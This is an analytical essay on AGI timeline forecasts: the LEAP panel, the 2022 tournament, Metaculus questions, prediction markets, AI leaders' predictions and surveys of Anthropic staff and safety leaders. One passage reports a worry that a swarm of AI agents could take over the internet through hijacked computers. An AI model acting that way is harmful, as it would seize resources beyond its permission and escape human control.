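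The impact question is also a poor guide to when panelists expect AGI, because many of them think very capable AI would change society slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later survey in which panelists had to suppose that AI progress by 2030 would be rapid. The institute defines this as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even then, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. An expert with these views could move their AGI forecast from 2060 to 2030 without much changing their forecast of AI's impact by 2040.

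### The AGI question

The panel first gave dates for AGI in the same survey of April and May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this to happen if it does.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is fixed at how well people performed in 2025. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

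Parts of this definition are strict. AI that fell short in one occupation wouldn't count as AGI, however well it did in the others, and neither would a system that a company kept for its own use. Other parts are lenient. The system may fail at a tenth of the tasks in every occupation, so AGI could exist while every profession still needed some people. If an accountant costs $60 an hour, a system that does an hour's worth of the same work for $300 passes the cost test, though few firms would buy it.

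The panel's written definition is still an improvement on most AGI forecasts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post on whether anyone can score such forecasts, contrasts it with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. However, the institute isn't entirely consistent. A footnote to its announcement describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile and doesn't include cost.

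The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Their date was slightly earlier than the experts', although in 2025 they had tended to expect less progress than experts.

These dates depend on both when a system gains the capability and when the panel agrees to call it AGI. Suppose one panelist expects a system to pass both tests in 2042 and the panel to argue about it for eight years, while another expects a system to pass in 2050 and everyone to agree at once. Both would answer 2050, though they disagree by eight years about the technology. A long argument is quite possible, because nobody is going to test a system in every non-physical occupation, and panelists will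 have to judge from partial evidence. Some may also vote according to their own definition of AGI rather than the institute's.

It is also unclear who would vote. The experts who answered the first survey were 37 years old on average, so by 2050 they would be in their early sixties, and the institute has committed to only three years of surveys. Panelists were therefore predicting the opinion of a future panel whose members they did not know. However, the question has a clear rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, which OpenAI's charter lacks.

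The date of 2050 is easy to misread because it is conditional. It is the median among futures in which the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answers leave a 20% chance that this won't happen, so the probability of agreement by 2050 is

0.80 × 50% = 40%

and the other dates need the same correction:

| Date | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|
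| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation between those years puts the overall median at about 2057. This is approximate because the median probability and the median year probably come from different experts, but it is the better figure to compare with other people's median dates.

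The difference can be much larger for an individual. Someone might think there is a 10% chance of AGI this century, and that if it came at all, it would come from a breakthrough in the next few years. They might give a conditional median of 2035, and a reader who saw only that date would think they expected AGI soon. The institute leaves out the condition in its heading, where it writes that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and Lee also gives 2050 as the panel's median without the condition.

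Each expert gave a personal range of years for AGI, and 2039 and 2065 are the medians of the lower and upper ends of those ranges. They show how unsure a typical expert is, not that a quarter of experts expect AGI by 2039. They also leave out disagreement between experts. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variance. If the same were true of AGI, the middle half of the panel's combined forecast would be about 1.4 times as wide, covering 37 years instead of 26.

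It is odd that the panel's date is later than 2047, the date the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave for HLMI. HLMI is harder to reach in most respects, and the panel had seen two and a half more years of progress. The need for agreement must account for some of the delay. The word "occupation" may account for more, because AI Impacts also got much later dates when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. The mix of experts probably isn't the reason, since the groups differed little in earlier surveys.

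### The "rapid progress" scenario

The panel had already answered a question about very advanced AI in its first survey. The institute described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, called "slow progress", "moderate progress" and "rapid progress". In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

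The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. Opinions differed sharply, and one expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% figure and used it as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

In November 2025, critics on an online forum objected that the panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than given a probability. The two can be very different. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

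A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance that progress really is rapid. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that case, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The expected share of votes is

ra + (1 − r)b

If the panel would always vote unanimously for the right answer, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and an expected share of 23% means a 23% chance. But if 60% would choose "rapid" when it was true and 20% when it wasn't, the same share would make *r* only 7.5%. If the 20% were 5% instead, *r* would be about 33%. Panelists didn't report *a* or *b*, so nobody can calculate *r* from their answers.

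One of the paper's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, replied on the forum. The author defended using a group's later judgment to settle a question that has no objective answer, because this lets the institute reward accuracy. The author also maintained that the results could still represent the probability that reality would best match each scenario, and offered to add the words "best matching". By early December the institute had gone further and revised the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The critics were right about this, as the new wording matches the question panelists answered.

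The AGI answers are another reason not to treat 23% as a probability. The rapid scenario is harder to reach than AGI as the institute defines it, because it includes physical tasks, compares AI with the best humans, and caps AI's cost at a professional's salary. If the panel had given that scenario a 23% chance by the end of 2030, it would be strange for it to give an easier milestone only a 20% chance by 2039. The AGI question's requirement that panelists agree could explain part of this, and a world can be closest to the rapid scenario without containing everything in it. But the simplest explanation is that the 23% was never a probability. The AGI question mostly avoids this fault because panelists estimate the chance that more than half the panel will agree, so someone who is certain that 30% will agree should answer 0%, not 30%.

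Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option. The author answered that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario. The software part soon looked less ambitious, because Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in February 2026 was already longer than eight hours, though METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work.

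A similar complaint followed another survey in February 2026, which asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters and sells their forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer to the survey's question.

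The institute has since made better use of its scenarios by having panelists assume them, without having to estimate how likely they are. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes a survey, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026, in which panelists made forecasts assuming first slow and then rapid AI progress by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one.

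The next survey, which ended on July 7, used the scenarios in the same way. Neither summary includes a new date for AGI, and no results from an autumn survey appear to have come out. In November, Lee was still using 2050 as the panel's date. The panel has therefore given only one set of AGI dates, from before the summer of 2026. Until the institute repeats the question, readers cannot know whether the respondents have changed their minds.

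## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

The LEAP panel's AGI date depends on what its members will think decades from now. Tournaments and forecasting websites instead usually set resolution criteria in advance, which define what counts as success. These criteria let outsiders check whether a forecast came true, but they can tie it to a test that nobody has much reason to run any more.

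### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022, three years before it launched LEAP. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked through four stages, partly in teams. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

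One question asked for the date of a single AI system that could do four things. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and answer questions well across many fields. It also had to solve programming problems of job-interview standard and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Another question asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The median answers were:

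| Group | Four-part system (90% range) | Bostrom affirms by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The last row deserves little weight because only nine AI experts answered the first question and only five answered the second. Superforecasters and experts disagreed on most subjects in the tournament, and they disagreed most about AI.

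Requiring Bostrom's verdict seems to add a decade or more to the forecasts. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the 50% point at about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. Superforecasters put over half their probability on the years from 2050 to 2100, when Bostrom, who was born in 1973, would be between 77 and 127. Presumably they were thinking about AGI in general, or expected someone else to take over as judge.

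The teams' written arguments were mostly about how much weight to give the previous two years. Forecasters who gave early dates extrapolated from recent language and image models. Those who gave late dates pointed to some 75 years of failed predictions about AI, and to experts who thought deep learning would need another breakthrough. One team questioned the test itself, noting that nobody was likely to build a system for exactly those four skills, and that a more capable system might come from developers with no interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

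### The follow-up survey

The institute surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, this time without rewards or teamwork. It now defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. In the earlier survey, superforecasters who took both had given a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. They evidently considered the new definition much harder to meet.

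ChatGPT came out on November 30, during the survey, so only some people had seen it when they answered. The best check on its effect is a question the institute asked in the same words both times, on whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The answers show no sign of a large shift toward earlier dates. The superforecasters' median probability rose from 2.75% to 3%, while the experts' fell from 16.9% to 10%, though only ten experts had answered the question in the tournament, compared with 58 afterwards.

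The same survey asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. This is the growth question again with an earlier deadline, so it should get a lower probability. It got a higher one from every group:

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
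| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

No group's medians could have come out in this order if everyone had applied the definition, so the name "transformative AI" must have changed many respondents' forecasts. The AI experts, who should have been least influenced by the name, gave transformative AI three times the probability.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its two best-known questions about AGI date from 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January, and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (Metaculus, 2020) in August. Each has four criteria, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists for the weaker question and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies for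 the stronger one:

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions to expose the machine |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
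| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

In both cases, one unified system must do everything, rather than a set of specialized programs. The general question can be settled by a demonstration, by a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or by a small committee.

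The tournament's four-part system was a mixture of the two, with the video game in place of the robot. Its definition was easier to meet than the general question's, as one team said at the time, though *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, treats them as the same. The superforecasters still expected the easier version in 2060, while Metaculus users at the time expected the harder one in 2040.

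### What keeps the questions open

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that models had met three of the four weaker criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. Since a different model met each criterion, none of them had met all three, though their successors should find the written tests easy. Todd notes that by September 2026 AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems far harder than any school exam.

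The Turing test is more debatable. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who knows the weaknesses of language models can ask questions that expose them, so a model that fools casual judges may fail with expert ones. The test is also awkward to arrange because the Loebner contest was last held in 2019.

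*Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible choice in 2020, when AI systems struggled with games that give few rewards along the way, but it has since become a tedious requirement. One trader bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The trader's only two reasons were the game and the rule about a unified system, which have little to do with how intelligent models had become.

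The main obstacle to resolving the general question is probably its requirement that a robot build a model car. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because AI might do remote office work or help with research long before it can meet this requirement. It also considers the definition too lenient in another respect, because it does not require long projects or original scientific ideas. Current models can probably meet the two exam-style criteria, but laboratories have moved on to harder benchmarks and have little reason to publish the subject-by-subject scores.

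Once models have the necessary ability, the forecast date depends on how long it takes someone to run the test. If there is always a 29% chance that someone will prove within the next year that a model meets all four weaker criteria, the median date stays about two years away, just as a constant 7% annual chance of AGI keeps its median date about nine and a half years away. The weaker question followed this pattern almost exactly, with a median two years away in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026, even though AI improved a great deal in those eighteen months. Forecasters may have had little idea when anyone would test a model on the game.

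### How the dates moved

The general question's median was about 50 years away in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. Later readings were:

| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
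| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between June and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Hadshar gives the 2022 figures, and Longterm Wiki saved those for February and March 2026. The rest appeared on Metaculus itself.

The biggest fall, of about thirty years, came before ChatGPT. One tournament team wrote in 2022 that the date for the general question had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", and linked the drop to models such as DALL-E 2, which makes images from text. Another team's notes mention Gato, a DeepMind system that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. The HLMI date in AI Impacts' survey of researchers that year had hardly changed since 2016. Metaculus users seem to have reacted to the new systems before the publicity, while most researchers reacted during or after it.

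The general date moved another eight years earlier between October 2022 and December 2024, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It moved a further 21 months earlier over the winter, around the time OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival.

The Metaculus median then rose by more than three years between February and October 2025, and the passage of time can explain at most eight months of that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and some forecasters may have expected more of it. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to 1,800, and Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight than old ones, so newcomers could have moved the median without anyone becoming more doubtful. We can't tell from the medians alone which explanation is right. Still, quoting only the lowest point would mislead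 readers, and Sarma and colleagues were still using the figure of five years in 2026, when the median was about seven years away.

In early 2026 the general date moved seven months earlier between late February and mid-March, soon after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but by June it had moved five months later again. Changes of this size are probably noise. The general date later moved more than two years earlier, to November 2030, and the date for the weaker question moved about ten months earlier. Both moves fit the rapid progress of 2026, though no single event clearly explains them.

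Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. The latest median was 28. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI question. Still, this order suggests that many users answer according to the questions' names rather than their criteria, or that they expect a delay before anyone runs the model car assembly test that the general AI question requires.

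### Betting on an announcement

Some prediction markets avoid having to test for AGI by paying out when a company says it has built it. In June 2026, prices on the exchange Kalshi implied a 64% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031, according to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* The company must say outright that it has achieved AGI, so "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. The claim doesn't have to be true, and the rules don't define AGI.

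Metaculus users at the time gave its general AI question only a 25% chance of resolving by March 2029. The comparison is rough because the groups differ and the Metaculus question requires a robot, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people expected companies to use the term AGI years before any system met a strict test. A firm needs only press coverage to qualify for the Kalshi market, so a start-up's reckless claim could resolve it.

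OpenAI alone seemed less likely to claim soon that it had achieved AGI. The Information reported around December 2025 that the odds of an OpenAI announcement in 2026 were 11 to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed Kalshi's odds in April as 15% for the same event and 44% for an announcement before 2030. Manifold's earlier market, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, resolved to "no" in August 2025.

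Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI before 2027 can be hard to settle. It covers an announcement by OpenAI "or an official representative", and it is unclear whether a casual remark in an interview would count. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gives the rules a C for clarity, because they rely on several sources and don't specify what happens if the sources conflict. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) rates the same contract as low risk. If the outcome is disputed, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on it.

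### What a crowd can and can't correct

The usual case for these platforms is that individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose each forecaster's date is wrong by a personal error, typically 20 years in either direction, plus a bias that everyone shares. Averaging 1,900 independent forecasts shrinks the personal part to about

20 / √1900 ≈ 0.5 years

but leaves the shared bias exactly as it was. If people who expect AGI soon are the ones who enjoy forecasting it, another thousand of them won't help.

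80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus has this problem, and the 2022 tournament shows how much the choice of forecasters may matter, even among people with good records on elections and wars. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. A few months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. Samotsvety used a different definition and had seen ChatGPT, but the follow-up survey found no sign that ChatGPT had moved the superforecasters much.

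The forecasts aren't independent either. Tournament teams cited Metaculus, Cotra's earlier forecasts and the AI Impacts surveys as reasons for their own dates. Groups that read each other's forecasts will tend to move together whether or not they are right. This weakens the argument of Sarma and colleagues, who find it somewhat reassuring that several independent methods have moved in the same direction.

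Markets pay people to correct shared bias, but this works poorly for distant dates. Suppose a trader in June 2026 is sure that the chance of an AGI announcement before 2031 is 70%, while the market price implies 73%. A 27-cent bet against it would return 30 cents on average, a gain of 11% after four and a half years, or about 2.4% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, a savings account may be a better use of the money. Large errors would still be worth correcting, but the Polymarket contract had only $10 of trading in one day in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that sports offer bettors quicker entertainment, and that people who make a prescient bet can still lose it on a technicality.

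Metaculus offers points instead of money, and its general question can stay open until 2199. Many users probably forecast carefully anyway, out of interest or pride. But in October 2025, users' two top-voted factors for the weaker question were a war over Taiwan (27 votes) and an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna (22), while reliable AI agents that could carry out more than 50 steps had one vote.

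## Predictions from inside AI companies and safety groups

The people who build AI, and the researchers who worry about it most, usually give their dates in essays, interviews and speeches. They set no resolution criteria and choose their own milestones. This table shows an earlier and a more recent forecast for nine of them:

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | More recent forecast |
|---|---|---|
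| Shane Legg | 2011: 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | December 2025: 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | March 2025: AGI in 5 to 10 years | February 2026: AGI in 5 to 8 years |
| Sam Altman | September 2024: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | February 2026: early superintelligence possible in about two years |
| Dario Amodei | October 2024: "powerful AI" possible as early as 2026 | June 2026: "powerful AI" likely if current trends last another year or two |
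| Elon Musk | July 2020: AI vastly smarter than humans in under 5 years | January 2026: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023: AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | August 2025: AGI in 5 to 20 years |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023: 95% sure of superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years | October 2025: major risks from AI in 5 to 10 years |
| Yann LeCun | March 2024: human-level AI at least a decade away, probably much more | October 2024: several years, if not a decade |
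| Gary Marcus | May 2022: no AGI by the end of 2029 | December 2024: AI will fail at least three of ten hard tasks through 2027 |

### Leaders who kept their dates

Shane Legg has given almost the same date for sixteen years. At the end of 2009, before DeepMind existed, he wrote on his blog that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average date of 2028. In a 2011 written interview, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His December 2025 forecast was for "minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do.

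Legg must have changed his mind about something in order to keep that date. Linear interpolation of his 2011 answers gives human-level AI about a 38% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. Once those years had passed without it, the same forecast gave it only a

(50% − 38%) / (100% − 38%) ≈ 19%

chance of arriving by 2028. To say 50% at that point, he must have found recent progress much more encouraging than he had expected in 2011, or have been thinking of an easier milestone. The word "minimal" suggests that the milestone explains at least some of it.

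Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also kept his forecast steady, though over a shorter period. In March 2025 the midpoint of his range was around September 2032, and in February 2026 it was around August 2032. He and Legg have worked at the same laboratory since 2010 and presumably see the same unreleased models, yet their dates are about four years apart. Most of the difference is probably because Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, requiring abilities such as inventing scientific theories.

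### Leaders whose dates moved

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved his forecasts earlier. In an essay of September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days"; three thousand days would be December 2032. A year later, he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said early versions of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away, according to Outlook Business.

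In the same speech Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centers than outside them. This describes a total, which a vast number of copies of a mediocre system could reach, so his claim may be as much about how many chips companies will install as about how clever AI will be. Fortune (2026) instead took it to mean that AI would surpass the intelligence of most humans. Altman also warned that the timeline was uncertain, as Deepali (2026) noted in *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*.

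Altman's June 2025 predictions, which TechRadar covered, are easier to check. He expected agents that do real mental work to arrive in 2025, systems that can produce novel insights in 2026, and robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and forecasts "powerful AI" instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. It must also run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. An AI could pass Legg's test for minimal AGI and still fall far short of this definition.

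In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He presented this as repeating the 2024 essay, although his earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI is "likely" if scaling laws hold for another year or two. These laws describe how AI improves as developers add computing power. Over twenty months, his wording became more confident while his earliest date moved later. He gave no probability in any of the three essays, so it is hard to tell whether he became more optimistic overall.

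By September 2026, Amodei thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He therefore asked companies to slow down, and in November he proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He made his earlier forecasts before proposing any slowdown, so if governments adopt these laws and powerful AI arrives in 2030, that won't show the forecasts were wrong.

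Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, has pushed back his forecasts. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single person in 2025 and smarter than all people combined by 2029. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he expected the first in 2026 or 2027 and the second in 2030 or 2031. A forecaster's median date can keep moving later without any mistake, but repeatedly predicting "probably next year" and missing is evidence of error, because each miss should have had less than an even chance of happening.

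### Researchers outside the companies

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, both moved their forecasts much earlier. Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and Bengio had expected human-level AI to take at least decades. Both changed their estimates to 5 to 20 years within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton gave the same range again in August 2025, when it covered 2030 to 2045 instead of 2028 to 2043. He was probably repeating a round figure that he had first given "without much confidence", though he may have become slightly more doubtful.

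Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta until he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company, is known as a skeptic. He thinks that language models can't reach human level and that AI must first learn how the physical world works. But in October 2024 he said that his estimate of "several years if not a decade" was compatible with Altman's few thousand days. He added that it could take much longer, as things in AI usually do. They disagreed mainly about the method and how likely a long delay was.

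Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has offered bets. In 2022 he offered Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, and Musk didn't accept. In December 2024 he agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. If *p* is the probability that AI succeeds, Brundage breaks even when

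2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*)

which makes *p* about 91%. Marcus could have accepted these terms while thinking that AI would probably succeed, so they say little about his own forecast. They imply great confidence on Brundage's side, unless he offered generous odds for the sake of the publicity.

### A survey of Anthropic's staff

Famous people's forecasts may not represent those of their colleagues. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions, and published the results in October. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, avoided the word AGI and described abilities instead. They listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for that. Some of the figures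 below come from a Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*:

| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Share of their own work AI will be able to do by 2030 (average) | 75% | 28% of those with jobs |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
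| AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The 91% is the share of employees who answered yes, not a probability. If every employee had thought a Nobel-level discovery 60% likely, all of them might have answered yes. The 39% is a little too high as a share of all US adults because Sacher and colleagues left out "don't know" answers, which made up 12 to 21% of the public's responses depending on the question. Counting them would put the figure between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip questions but could not answer "don't know".

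When the polling firm repeated the survey with 7,613 US adults in September, the figure rose from 39% to 44%. That is a large change for one month, and probably not due to chance with samples of this size. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, so the percentages themselves are less certain than the increase.

Anthropic also fed each person's answers into its own economic model. The median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Neither group forecast growth directly, so these figures probably depend as much on the model as on the answers. When the LEAP panel's experts forecast growth themselves, their median for advanced economies was only 5% a year in 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

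The two groups made different forecasts but gave similar answers about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the forecasts differ because employees have had a different experience of AI, and doubt that employees have a different theory of the labor market.

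### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed those due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the organizers asked respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

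The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Half of the respondents put their 50% date between 2031 and 2036, and all of them put it between 2027 and 2045. Some thought that physical work would hold AI back, and one would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

Published AI researchers, when asked a similarly worded question, had put the full automation of labor in 2116. The safety leaders didn't have to consider the hardest tenth of jobs, and they answered more than two years later. Even so, a gap of 83 years is hard to explain unless the safety leaders are a very unusual group. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050 if the panel ever agreed that it existed, and none of the 59 safety leaders gave a date that late.

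One commenter on the results complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared views, given them essays by central figures to read, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organizer replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the essays. That reply doesn't address another commenter's point that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety.

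The survey offers weak evidence of this kind of selection. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future, with a correlation of −0.25. If people who expect AGI soon worry more, and worried people join the field, then the field will attract people who expect AGI soon. But the correlation explains only about 6% of the variation, and with 59 people it could easily be due to chance.

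### Incentives and inside information

80,000 Hours notes that company leaders have an incentive to give early dates, since they want to promote their work and raise money, and that people who are optimistic about AI are the ones who end up running AI companies. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) argues that claims such as "AGI by 2027" have provided the rationale for a boom in capital spending. Anthropic's staff may be under similar influences. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the firm as a $1 trillion public company, so employees who own shares have a large financial stake in AI's success. They also hear from Amodei constantly, through essays, long internal memos and talks to the whole company twice a month, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Their 1,334 answers are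 therefore probably far from independent.

But money alone doesn't explain the pattern of dates well. Legg had nearly the same date before he had a company. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton publicized his new dates as he was leaving Google. LeCun gave late dates while working for a company that was spending billions on AI. Company leaders also sometimes try to lower expectations. In January 2025, when rumors spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, Altman told fans to lower theirs, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. Amodei's call for a slowdown could cost Anthropic revenue, though a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also work as advertising. Skeptics have interests too, since LeCun's company is betting on an alternative to language models and Marcus is known for criticizing them.

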